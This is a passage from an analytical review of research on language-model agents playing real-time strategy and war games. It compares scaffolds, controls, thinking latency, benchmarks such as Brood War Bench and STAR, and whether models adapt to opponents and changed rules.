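The choice of race mattered just as much. At level 7, HIMA won 82% of games as Protoss against Zerg, 14% as Zerg against Zerg and 0% as Terran against Zerg. Ahn and colleagues suspect that the scripts controlling the units caused the gap, because Terran armies need the most careful unit control. Each race also had its own specialists, so the scripts may not be the whole explanation. But the planner was always GPT-4o-mini, so its strategic ability can't explain the range from 0% to 82%.

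### Checking orders and predicting their effects

Some scaffolds leave the plan to the model but catch its mistakes. In StarEvolve, a planner writes orders in plain English and an executor turns them into game commands. Each has a verifier that can send its work back, for up to three rounds. The planner's verifier is another language model call that compares the orders with a list of expert rules. The executor's verifier is an ordinary program that checks the format, the cost and whether the target exists.

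The rules contain a good deal of strategy. Some are always in the prompt, while others, such as "Supply is low! Build a Pylon immediately," appear only when a program detects the relevant situation. One sample prompt includes a warning that the enemy will launch a fierce attack at 3:00 and an instruction to start producing fighting units by 2:30.

Shen and colleagues tested every combination of planner and verifiers with Qwen2.5-7B at level 7, in 60 games each.

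| | Without verifiers | With verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Without planner | 1 win (2%) | 24 wins (40%) |
| With planner | 22 wins (37%) | 33 wins (55%) |

Each part's measured contribution depends on the order in which the parts are added. The verifiers add 38 points to the bare system but 18 once the planner is there. The planner adds 35 points without the verifiers and 15 with them. Averaging over the two orders gives about 28 points for the verifiers and 25 for the planner. An ablation that only removes parts from the finished system would measure contributions of 18 and 15 points, leaving 20 of the 53 points gained unexplained.

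Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 72 won games. To select good examples, they scored each action by what happened over the next 20 steps, or about 30 seconds:

score(aₜ) = Σₖ₌₁²⁰ 0.95ᵏ Σₘ (Vₘ(oₜ₊ₖ) − Vₘ(oₜ))

Here Vₘ(o) is the value of measure m in observation o. The measures include the worth of all units and buildings, as well as the number of soldiers and miners. An action scores well if these measures rise soon afterwards, and later gains count for less.

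Training on the high-scoring actions raised the win rate at level 7 from 55% to 73%. In a separate test of 20 games between Terran players, the win rate was 42% after training on all the won games without this filter, against 73% with it. The paper presents the method as self-improvement but also mentions distilling data from stronger models such as DeepSeek, so part of the gain may come from those models.

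*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a world model called StarWM, a system that predicts how a situation will change after a given action. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, on 50,407 examples from a scripted bot's games to predict what a player would see five seconds later. During a match, the playing model proposes orders, StarWM predicts the result, and the playing model then keeps or changes the orders.

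In one example, the playing model planned to build a Supply Depot, the Terran counterpart of a Pylon. StarWM's forecast showed minerals falling to 50 with 18 supply still unused, so the model trained a worker instead. StarWM helps a model manage its economy more than anticipate an opponent, because it predicts the player's own side well but its forecasts of enemy positions were slightly worse than assuming nothing would change.

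Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time, with Qwen3-8B as the playing model, in 20 games per version at level 7.

| Version | Wins in 20 games | Time stuck at supply limit | Orders the game could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0 | 59% | 25% |
| With a second look at the orders | 1 | 9% | 78% |
| With a forecast from untrained Qwen3-8B | 2 | 10% | 78% |
| With a forecast from StarWM | 4 | 6% | 82% |

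Most of the improvement in economic management came from asking the model to reconsider, before it had any forecast. The number of wins increases steadily down the table, but even the difference between zero and four wins could be due to chance. Combining StarWM with the Chain of Summarization gave the best result, seven wins in 20.

### What a fair attribution needs

Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of the scaffold and the model separately, changing each while keeping the other fixed. The table adds up their results at levels 5, 6 and 7.

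| Playing model | Direct answers | With StarWM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 win in 60 | 8 wins in 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13 wins in 60 | 28 wins in 60 |

In these games, the model mattered at least as much as the scaffold. Switching to the larger model added 12 wins without StarWM and 20 with it, while StarWM added 7 wins for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. StarEvolve gives a weaker version of the same result. At level 6, with the same scaffold, Qwen2.5-7B won 55% of its games and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 won 73%.

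However, a bare scaffold tests whether a model can issue valid commands as well as whether it can plan. In StarEvolve's barest version, most of the model's decisions were unusable, so a sensible plan could fail because of a wrong ID number. A better control would reliably translate the model's orders into game commands but offer no strategic advice.

Researchers can also keep the scaffold and replace the model with something that doesn't plan. A player that picks legal moves at random sets a baseline, but usually a very low one. In *RuleSmith* (2026), which uses language models to balance the rules of a strategy game, two small models won every reported game against a random player. *RuleSmith* notes that the models' performance also reflects the prompts and strategy guidance they were given.

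A scripted player is a more informative baseline than a random one. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) covers ten modern board games. In it, each of three simple players played 60 three-player matches against two language models. On the benchmark's scale, the random player averaged 0.8%, a player with fixed scores for each kind of move 10%, and a search program using those same scores 44.6%. A model that scores well above the random player might still do no better than the search program.

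Scripts can play simple games well. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs that played 16 single-player text games with no model involved. Compared with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, they did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. According to the paper, a complete program is much harder to write for two-player games, where the opponent's strategy matters.

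Results also depend on how much the model reasons. In *RevengeBench* (2026), models try to reconstruct a hidden game-playing program from its behaviour. With GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, switching from one coding scaffold to another cut the average error from 0.15 to 0.12. With the scaffold held fixed, more reasoning reduced the error in every game, including from 0.26 to 0.14 in Halite. Both scaffolds were general coding tools, so the small difference between them is weak evidence of how much a scaffold full of StarCraft advice would matter.

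None of the six StarCraft II systems has had all the controls it needs.

| System | What the researchers compared | A useful missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Expert Prompt | The same model with less advice | A program that follows the manual's rules |
| Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting | The full system and a baseline | The state machine and the memory on their own |
| EpicStar | The full system and a lookup with no model | The original bot, or a script that fills the gaps |
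| HIMA | One trained model, with and without the planner | Three specialists with a random choice between them |
| StarEvolve | Every combination of planner and verifiers | A program that follows the expert rules |
| StarWM | Two models, with and without the forecast | The scripted bot that supplied the training games |

Most of these controls would be cheap, since a script needs no calls to a language model and can play hundreds of games.

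### Should the scaffold count as part of the player?

One argument for treating the model and its scaffold together as the right thing to test is that people also plan with help. A general has a staff, manuals, maps and officers who carry out orders, and nobody concludes from this that the general can't plan. A professional StarCraft player relies on openings that other players worked out. By this argument, removing the scaffold only shows how the model copes with a handicap no user would impose on it.

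The argument is convincing if the question is what a complete system can do, since a win by HIMA counts whichever part of HIMA deserves the credit. It is less convincing as a defence of the claim that a language model can plan a war, because that depends on what kind of help the model receives. StarWM's forecasts and StarEvolve's cost checks supply information or catch errors, and the model still has to choose. EpicStar's memory supplies the choice itself, so the credit for planning belongs to whatever produced that memory.

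Human planners can also revise the manual when it no longer fits the situation. The attack rule in Hierarchical Expert Prompt forbids an army of 100 supply from attacking, even if the opponent has just lost every soldier. A good human planner would ignore the rule and attack, and a test of planning should include situations where the model has to do the same.

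## What happens when the game does not wait for the model to think?

According to Zhang and colleagues, the software that runs language-model agents in StarCraft II typically pauses the game at each decision until the model answers. Human players get no such pause, and without it a model can give sensible orders and still lose because they arrive too late.

Brood War runs at 24 frames a second, so the game advances 720 frames while a model thinks for 30 seconds. Ontañón and colleagues say a typical game lasts 25 minutes, or 36,000 frames. A model that spent 30 seconds on every decision would make 50 decisions in that time, while a scripted opponent could act on every frame.

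The model can take even longer to respond to a particular event. If enemy troops appear just after it receives a description of the game, the orders it gives 30 seconds later won't account for them. The next description includes the troops, but the model needs another 30 seconds to respond to it. A thinking time of L seconds therefore causes a delay of L to 2L seconds, averaging 1.5L if events are equally likely at any moment. When L is 30, the average is 45 seconds, or 1,080 frames.

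### Pausing, queuing and letting the game run

A match that pauses while the model thinks tests how good its decisions are, but not whether it can make them in time. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of 12 video games, compares StarCraft II with and without the pause. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2024 or 2025. At an easy level, all three had perfect scores in paused games, but only GPT-4o kept its perfect score in real time. At the hard level, all three scored zero in real time. Gemini took 99 seconds per step on average, GPT-4o 27 and GPT-4o-mini 20. GPT-4o-mini was faster than GPT-4o but did worse in real time at the easy level, so something besides speed mattered.

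Queuing orders gives the player's units something to do while the model thinks. TextStarCraft II does this, mainly to save calls to the model. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a paper on an agent for fast video games, calculates how far ahead the queue must extend. If a reply takes L seconds, the orders already in the queue must last at least that long, or the player will stand idle. The new orders must cover the next request, which takes another L seconds. The model therefore has to plan at least 2L seconds past the game state it was given, which is a minute if it thinks for 30 seconds. A longer queue protects against slower replies but delays the first order that can respond to anything new. This delay is tolerable while a player is building a base but dangerous once fighting starts.

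If the game keeps running without a queue, something else has to play while the model thinks. LLM-PySC2's simultaneous requests keep the wait from growing but don't remove it. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs a slow planner with a fast player. The planner, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, takes a median of 27.6 seconds to produce a plan. About once a minute, it sets targets for workers and bases, spending priorities, and conditions for attack and retreat. Meanwhile the player, Jev, which picks from a list of options instead of writing text, chooses an order in a median of 0.42 seconds, guided by the last valid plan.

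This pair played Protoss against the built-in Zerg AI. It played one game each at levels 5, 6 and 8 and two at level 7, and won all but the level 8 game. Jev alone played one game at level 2 and had not won after 20 minutes. A second base costs 400 minerals, and Jev never had more than 335 at any request because it kept buying things it could already afford. In the combined system, GPT-6 Astra's plan gave the new base priority, and the software hid cheaper purchases until there were enough minerals for it. The decision to save for a base is still good half a minute later, so a slow planner can make it.

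The comparison rests on six games played at different levels. Between the two versions, Ma, Zhao and colleagues also improved how options were described and how orders were handled, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from planning.

Models can also do the slow thinking before the match. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a program that then plays Brood War without the model's help. In *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, which takes about 19 seconds per response, worked between arcade games, studying Jev's failures and writing instructions for it. Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2 out of 100.

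### Brood War Bench

The most direct test of recent models at a live RTS game is Ben Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* (September 2026), in which coding agents played full games of Brood War against each other. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and xAI's Grok, which let a model run commands and, in some cases, start helper agents. Each entrant was a model, in some cases at a stated reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes to itself before it answers. This is one developer's test, with 171 matches in all. Every entrant in the top ten played 18 matches, and these totals fit a tournament in which each of 19 entrants played every other entrant once.

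| Model | Reasoning effort | Wins in 18 matches | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Highest | 18 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 16 | 17.2 |
| Claude Fable | Not stated | 15 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 14 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 13 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 12 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 12 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest | 11 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 9 | 23.8 |
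| GPT-5.6 Terra | Highest | 9 | 15.8 |

GPT-6 Astra won more matches when it reasoned more, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse at its highest effort than at its lowest. With 18 matches per entrant, even Astra's rise from 14 wins to 18 could be chance. The table does show that acting more often was not enough to win. At its highest effort, Astra won every match while acting half as often as at low effort. GPT-5.6 Luna acted almost twice as often as Astra did at its highest effort and won half of its matches. For comparison, AlphaStar was capped at 264 actions a minute.

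Swerdlow found that older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based and lost their bases while they were thinking. Newer models took more account of the time they spent thinking but sometimes made the same mistake. Codex benefited when its opponents did this. In Protoss games, it often sent a Probe, the Protoss worker, across the map to attack the opponent's workers or buildings. A single worker does little damage, but the opposing agent would neglect everything else while it spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond, which meant at least 576 frames without a new order.

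Codex also often divided its work among helper agents, one for the economy, one for producing the army and one for commanding it. This let several agents think at once, but in these games it left none of them in charge of the overall plan, and they rarely communicated. The agent commanding the army, unaware that the others were planning a larger one, sent each new unit straight into an attack, so the units arrived one at a time at a defended base.

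Grok 4.6 was the worst case of inaction. In one match at its highest effort, it issued only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit. In two other matches, it made three Marines and two Zealots, none of which reached the enemy base.

Claude Fable more often tried to develop an economy and advanced technology. It won one match after reaching Mutalisks, a flying Zerg unit that requires several earlier buildings. In another, it built a Factory and an Academy, but Claude Opus 5 overran it before it had used them to produce an army.

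Swerdlow concluded that no model played beyond beginner level. He expected a beginner to win every match with a photon rush, an early attack that uses defensive cannons built near the enemy's base. He based this on watching the games, but some details support it. For example, Grok had no soldiers, yet its match lasted 43 minutes.

### STAR: the same war game with and without a clock

Brood War Bench has no paused matches to compare with its live ones. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) provides that comparison with STAR, a benchmark that runs the same kind of contest in turns and in real time. Two models command equal forces on a grid of 15 by 15 hexagons, under fog of war, and each tries to destroy the other's units. The game is mainly about battlefield tactics, with far less economic planning than StarCraft. A model has unlimited time to think in the turn-based mode,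 while in real time its agent reads the state of the game and sends orders in a continuous loop.

STAR reports win rates, ordinary Elo ratings and a performance-weighted rating that gives more credit for quick wins with few losses. After each match, the weighted rating R becomes

R′ = R + K·M·(S − E), where M = 1 + αU + βT.

S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the share of wins that the ratings predict, and K is 32. U is the proportion of units that survive, T is the proportion of the time limit unused, and α and β are the weights on U and T. If M is fixed at 1, the formula is ordinary Elo.

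Li, Chen and colleagues observe that weak models' weighted ratings are lower than their ordinary ratings, and infer that these models sacrifice a lot to win. A simpler explanation is that M in the formula is never less than 1, so it enlarges rating losses as well as gains and pushes weak models further down however they play. In the turn-based results, the weighted ratings near both ends of the table are about 1.4 to 1.5 times as far from the average of 1000 as the ordinary ones, so they add little information about the quality of the victories.

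The turn-based tournament had 14 models and the real-time tournament had 18, with nine in both. The two sets of ratings come from separate pools, so the table also ranks those nine models among themselves.

| Model | Turn-based: weighted rating | Win rate | Real-time: weighted rating | Win rate | Rank among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1206 | 100% | 843 | 21% | 1st to 8th |
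| DeepSeek-Chat | 1167 | 81% | 1085 | 62% | 2nd to 3rd |
| GLM-4.6 | 1099 | 71% | 1181 | 75% | 3rd to 1st |
| Qwen3-32B | 1007 | 54% | 791 | 17% | 4th to 9th |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 1006 | 50% | 972 | 42% | 5th to 6th |
| Qwen3-14B | 973 | 39% | 1013 | 57% | 6th to 4th |
| Qwen3-8B | 925 | 30% | 977 | 45% | 7th to 5th |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 877 | 23% | 1157 | 73% | 8th to 2nd |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 835 | 14% | 915 | 34% | 9th to 7th |

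The cleanest comparisons are between two versions of the same model, a "Thinking" version that reasons at length and an "Instruct" version that answers more directly. Qwen3-30B Thinking was 128 points ahead of its Instruct version in turn-based play but 184 points behind in real time. Kimi K2 Thinking was 371 points ahead of its Instruct version in turn-based play and 73 points behind in real time.

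The number of actions each model took may explain this result. Qwen3-30B Instruct averaged 492 actions per game with a 31% error rate, while the slower Thinking version averaged 95 with a 19% error rate. If those rates apply to all actions, Instruct made about 340 valid moves per game and Thinking made about 77.

The real-time ranks also depend on how each model is hosted. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute part of GLM-4.6's success to highly optimised servers, so it might do worse on others. The sample also seems small, because several turn-based win rates are exact multiples of 1/13, as they would be if each model played each of its 13 opponents once. These models are about a year older than the best ones in Brood War Bench.

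### Slow thinking or poor strategy?

The outcome of a live match doesn't show whether the loser was too slow or had a bad plan. Playing the same games with and without pauses helps to separate the two. When Pan and colleagues paused their games while the models thought, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of six types of game. When the games ran on, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, compared with 13.5 for Jev, because it made mostly better decisions but made them too late. These were arcade games such as Snake and Tetris, where a one-second delay can be fatal, so the penalty is probably smaller in a strategy game.

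*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also separates how much a model thinks from the speed of its servers. It uses 50 tasks in games and on websites, with three different clocks. One stops while the model thinks, one follows real time, and one advances by a second for every 64 tokens (fragments of text) the model generates. Claude Opus 5 at high effort completed 70% of the tasks with the clock stopped, 30% on the token clock and 14% in real time. Slowness can't explain the 30% of tasks it failed with the clock stopped. The drop from 70% to 30% is due to long reasoning at a standard speed, and the further drop to 14% reflects actual response times.

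With the clock stopped, high effort improved all six models that Tang and colleagues tested, but it had mixed effects under time pressure. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests models in live play of the team battle game League of Legends, where GPT-6 Astra completed 25% of its tasks at low effort but only 16.7% at high effort. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, was faster at low effort, taking 2.8 seconds per request compared with 7.5 for Astra, but it completed only 5.6% of the tasks.

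A slow model can also win if its decisions are good enough. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game during each model call, then adds the measured thinking time to the game clock. GPT-5.5 took about 16 seconds per decision, while the other models took 4 to 7 seconds. It still had the highest average win rate as first player, at 60%.

How much slowness hurts a model also depends on its opponents. In *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on a shooting game, GPT-5.4's score in competitive play fell from 0.54 when the game was turn-based to 0.33 in real time, while the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B held steady or improved slightly. The small model may not have played any better, because its opponents had become worse. Similarly, all of Astra's opponents in Brood War Bench were language models that also stopped to think, so its 18 wins don't show that 12.6 actions a minute would be enough against a fast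 human or a good script.

The failures in Brood War Bench have different causes. The paralysis caused by a single Probe came from slow thinking, so pausing the game would fix it. The helpers sent soldiers in one at a time because they lacked shared plans, and a pause would not change that.

Neither explanation fits Grok's 43 minutes without an army well. Its log for that match contains 11,138 reasoning tokens, which would take less than three minutes to generate at 64 tokens a second. Most of the match therefore passed with no recorded reasoning or action. Swerdlow likewise describes Grok's games more as failures to keep observing and acting than as bad strategy.

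The best evidence of poor strategy comes from games in which Swerdlow helped direct Codex. In those games, Codex was much better at timing its attacks and coordinating its helpers. Guidance doesn't make a model generate text faster, so Codex's weaker play on its own was at least partly due to poor planning.

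## Do models adapt to their opponents and to changed rules?

A player who can time an attack well may still lose by making the same attack against every opponent. Adapting means changing what one does in response to new information, and these games can test it at three levels:

- Within a game, players change their plan because of what they have found out about the present opponent.
- Between games, players do better in later games because of what happened in earlier ones. A language model's own parameters normally stay fixed from one game to the next, so anything it learns has to reach it through notes that the scaffold carries over.
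- Under changed rules, players cope with costs, units or victory conditions that differ from those they know.

An overall win rate doesn't show whether a player adapts. In an invented example, half of a player's opponents rush and half stay at home and build. Early defence wins 90% of games against the rushers and 20% against the builders, while fast expansion wins 30% and 80%, so either plan wins 55% overall. A player who scouts and chooses the right plan for each opponent wins 85%, but a much stronger player who never scouts might win 85% too. To detect adaptation, researchers have to vary the opponent and look at the results against each kind separately.

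### Opponents of different styles in Red Alert

*From Winning to Understanding*, a benchmark from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, varies the opponent. Six models act as commanders in 30-minute matches of Red Alert. Each can give a limited number of orders, at long intervals, and the executor always turns the same order in the same situation into the same moves. Clicking speed and luck in execution therefore don't affect the comparison.

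The benchmark has three tests. In the first, models face AI opponents with distinct styles. In the second, they play each other for Elo-style ratings. The third measures how well they follow human instructions during play, such as orders to surround the enemy or keep fragile units at the back. The software also logs economic growth, spending, combat losses and how much of the map the player can see, so a defeat can be traced to causes such as poor scouting or badly fought battles.

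The first test measures robustness to what the abstract calls "rules-as-variable" perturbations. The rules that vary may well be the opponents', although the phrase suggests the game's. Red Alert's AI opponents follow rules of their own, and the accompanying lay summary describes matches against opponents of different styles. If only the opponents' rules vary, the test measures adaptation to opponents and provides little evidence about adaptation to changed costs or units.

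None of the six models came first on all three tests. A model could manage its economy well but coordinate its troops poorly, or follow instructions precisely but falter against opponents that adapted. This is a reason to distrust a single overall score, though with so few models and tests, some differences in ranking would occur by chance. Following an instruction is also a different skill from noticing that a plan has stopped working. When a plan fails, the model has to find a new aim itself rather than get one from a person, as it does in Civilization V when it switches from one kind of victory to another.

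### Scouting, preparing and cooperating in Beyond All Reason

Kim and colleagues split the problem up further by testing vision-language models, which read images as well as text, in full games of Beyond All Reason and in five mini-games that each emphasise one strategic demand. The game paused for each model response, so slowness can't explain the losses. Each model played 30 games per setting against the built-in AI at three difficulty levels, and people played ten through the same interface. The table gives win rates at levels 1, 2 and 3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was the strongest model in full games, and for Grok 4.6.

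| Task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Grok 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game, one against one | 100 / 43 / 30% | 73 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Full game, two against two | 83 / 40 / 20% | 83 / 10 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Full game, three against four | 17 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 80% |
| Full game, four players, each alone | 20 / 7 / 0% | 7 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 70% |
| Meet production targets in time | 93 / 67 / 20% | 100 / 83 / 23% | 100 / 100 / 60% |
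| Defend several sites against staggered attacks | 93 / 60 / 37% | 80 / 13 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 60% |
| Scout and destroy a fortified base | 90 / 47 / 20% | 100 / 57 / 30% | 100 / 100 / 70% |
| Fight beside an AI ally | 100 / 40 / 13% | 47 / 23 / 7% | 100 / 80 / 70% |
| Prepare for enemy waves announced in advance | 77 / 43 / 13% | 23 / 10 / 0% | 100 / 80 / 60% |

Of these tasks, the fortified base comes closest to testing whether a model can read its opponent, because the model has to scout the defences before choosing an approach. Most models succeeded at the easiest level. They did much worse at preparing for the announced waves, where the player already knows what is coming and has nothing to scout. Apart from Gemini, no model won more than 27% of those games even at level 1. For most of these models, then, finding out about the enemy was less of a problem than using that information to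 build the right army and put it in the right place.

Adding opponents hurt the models most. At level 1, Gemini won every duel but only a fifth of its four-player games. Some drop is expected, since an evenly matched player would win about a quarter of four-player games, but people won all of theirs. Every model's share of army strength fell to about 0.3 in the four-player and three-against-four games, where 0.5 is an even share.

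Kim and colleagues' scaffold has two parts meant for reacting to events. The first is a set of triggers that calls the model when something critical happens, because it otherwise decides only once per minute of game time. The second lets the model write conditional routes, in which a group of soldiers moves on to its next command once its own state meets a condition. In 30 duels at level 2, Gemini won 13 with the full scaffold, 10 without the triggers, 6 without memory and 4 without the conditional routes. The drop of three wins without the triggers could easily be chance, but the drop of nine without the routes probably isn't. The clearest benefit came from deciding the next step in advance, which is closer to foresight than to reacting.

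### A war game with an unpublished engine

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) introduces a small two-player war game with private code, to keep models from relying on memorised games. It is played in turns on a 13-by-7 grid under fog of war. Each turn, a player may take three actions and send one message.

A player can win by force by hitting the enemy base twice with a tank or by launching a nuclear weapon. To launch, the player must have a working silo and 25 uranium and must have located the enemy base. Uranium stocks stay secret, and launches resolve at the end of the turn. If both sides launch in the same turn, both lose.

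The prompt explains the rules without recommending an opening, although during data collection it included advice to scout early with a drone and push tanks into enemy territory. The model keeps no memory of its own between turns. Each turn it receives what it can currently see, enemy buildings found earlier, the results of its last turn and the record of diplomacy, but no record of fighting before that last turn. This limits how much it could learn about an opponent's habits within a match.

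Fifteen models played 54 matches. Nuclear launches decided 46 of them, tanks decided four, accepted ultimatums decided three, and one ended in an agreed peace. In all 46 nuclear matches, the loser never launched. Ricci originally interpreted this as a failure of deterrence but withdrew that interpretation because the loser could not have known that a bomb was on its way.

All the launches came between turns 16 and 23, so the models had mostly settled on the same race to the bomb. Tank victories took 12.3 turns on average and nuclear victories 18.9, and Ricci infers from this that the models tried the tank attack too seldom. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tank attack has to succeed before the bomb is ready. Tank victories are therefore bound to be early, and the failed attacks are counted among the nuclear results. The win rate of all players who tried a tank attack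 would be a better measure.

The rules also changed while Ricci was collecting the matches, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In the first 18 matches, the base could take four tank hits, and all 18 ended with a bomb. In the next 36, the base could take only two hits, and tanks won four matches. An increase in tank wins is what one would expect if models noticed that the attack had become easier, but the difference could be chance, and other rules and the pairings also changed.

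A better test would change one rule in a game familiar to the models, tell them about the change, and check whether they stop doing what the old rule rewarded. For example, it could make shield batteries in StarCraft II cost five times as much and check whether a model still orders them as soon as Roaches appear.

The models coped fairly well with a rulebook they had just been given. The game rejected 295 of their 5,258 actions, or 5.6%. In about 58% of the rejected actions, the model had lost track of the half-hidden board and chose squares it couldn't see, units that no longer existed or weren't its own, or targets that had gone. The rest, mostly breaches of rules about range, movement and building, made up about 2.4% of all actions.

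### What separated winners from losers in *Age of LLM*

Invalid output explains less of the results than one might expect. The game discards an illegal action, which still counts as one of the player's three actions that turn. If a reply is in the wrong format, the software requests another, and after three failed attempts it pauses the match and restarts the turn, so no player lost a turn to bad formatting.

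| Model | Won–lost | Illegal actions | Failed replies (all matches) | Seconds of thought per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7–0 | 5.6% | 7 | 289 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 8–2 | 4.9% | 2 | 50 |
| MiniMax M3 | 5–2 | 6.1% | 28 | 662 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 2–3 | 1.1% | 0 | 53 |
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 2–7 | 5.6% | 36 | 326 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0–5 | 8.0% | 25 | 257 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0–4 | 8.6% | 0 | 7 |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between illegal actions and points per match was −0.35, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.20). GPT-5.5 and MiMo 2.5 Pro had the same rate of illegal actions but nearly opposite records, and Gemini Pro 3.1 made the fewest illegal moves but lost more often than it won. Thinking time and the amount of text generated predicted results no better. Grok 4.3 thought for only seven seconds a turn and lost every match, but it played only four.

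The ranking is tentative, as Ricci acknowledges, because models played between three and 15 matches each, against different opponents. Efficiency in the uranium race probably separated the winners from the other models. Measuring it would require comparing the turn on which each side could first have launched.

### Experience cards

In the matches described so far, models started without lessons from earlier ones, but several systems do carry lessons forward. Models in LLM Skirmish can rewrite their programs between rounds, and Jin and colleagues' Civilization agent turns each game into advice for the next. The most striking gain in an RTS game comes from *STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Red Alert system. Four of its researchers also worked on the Red Alert benchmark.

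During a match, a Strategic Agent sets priorities, a Logistics Agent handles building and production, and a Tactical Agent moves the troops. They work at different speeds without waiting for one another. After the match, a Review Agent reads the record and proposes lessons. Each lesson starts as a candidate and becomes an "experience card" only if later matches support it. Counterexamples can narrow or revise a card.

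Each card names a situation, some courses of action with a strength for each, an example order, a weight and a confidence. One card applies when the player can train infantry and has fewer than six in the field. It favours rocket soldiers (0.40) slightly over riflemen (0.35), and most strongly favours keeping a reserve of cash (0.60). When the Strategic Agent is about to decide, the software scores every card in the library,

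score = match with the present situation × weight × confidence,

and puts the few highest-scoring cards in the prompt.

Tian and colleagues ran 80 matches in a row against the game's Normal AI, with GLM-5.1 as the model. The library grew from ten cards to 16, and nine of the cards were revised, 14 times in total. Some early cards had been too sweeping, such as a rule to always switch to the attack once the technology was complete. The researchers then froze the library and tested the system with and without it. The system won all ten matches with the cards and three of ten without them.

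The samples are small, so the true win rates could lie anywhere from 11% to 60% without the cards and from 72% to 100% with them. But a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the cards worked. The review process generated them from the system's own games, whereas GPT-3.5 received a human expert's manual in Hierarchical Expert Prompt.

The cards were tested on only one map, with one random seed, and against the same opponent as in the 80 practice matches, so it is unknown whether they would work under other conditions. Much of what the system learned also looks like general competence. In the early matches it began production late, had the wrong number of ore harvesters and pursued technology too soon, and fixing these mistakes would help against nearly any opponent.

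The researchers did go on to play ten matches against an AI that rushes and ten against one that "turtles", meaning that it defends and builds up for the late game. Both runs started from the same 16 cards and went on learning. Three cards ended up different:

| Subject of the card | After ten matches against the rusher | After ten matches against the turtler |
|---|---|---|
| Making vehicles | Spend down to about 100 cash, one vehicle at a time | With a second refinery, build above 1,500 cash and stop near 800 |
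| Expanding | Put the second refinery before radar and technology | Add a third refinery and another war factory together |
| Attacking | Build advanced units in short batches and wait for an opening | Attack with six or more units when few enemies are in view |

These are sensible responses to the two styles. But Tian and colleagues report only how the cards changed, not whether the system won more often, so we can't tell whether the adapted advice helped. Each new candidate had support from only one match when the runs ended. A useful next experiment would swap the libraries on a new map, giving the cards learned against the rusher to a system facing the turtler, and vice versa. If the cards hold knowledge about opponents, each library should do best against the opponent it was learned from.

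### Practice without improvement

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a much less encouraging result from a game with no opposing player. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) covers Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the game's opening segment 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook and a card database, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted towards the goal, so they could experiment in the rest.

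All three models' scores barely changed and stayed far below an experienced player's throughout. Such a player reaches about 20 of the 21 objectives. The models' main tactical weakness was taking "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens the day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play.

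They also experimented very little. A coarse count gives 32 types of starting deck, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. A player could try most of the types in 24 practice runs, but each model used the same type in at least half of its runs, and in some cases in all of them. Gemini rushed through its last four practice runs to get to the ones that counted.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide, which raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives. It later reported a larger effect from a more robust guide with step-by-step instructions. So the models could use good advice written by someone else. A few informal trials with other scaffolds gave no significant improvement, though Epoch AI says a better set-up might.

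Several differences might explain the contrast with STRATA's ten wins out of ten. STRATA played 80 games, while Epoch AI's agents played at most 30. STRATA's lessons also had to hold up over several matches before they counted, whereas Epoch AI's agents decided for themselves what to write down and what to try next. The games also differ, and GLM-5.1's early mistakes in Red Alert may have been unusually easy to correct. I can only guess which difference matters without an experiment that uses STRATA's review process to keep the notes for Earthborne Rangers.

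### Opponents who negotiate

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over pre-First World War Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the board's 34 supply centres. In each turn of the "full-press" version, players exchange public or private messages, then issue their orders simultaneously. They can break their promises, so adapting to an opponent includes judging whom to believe.

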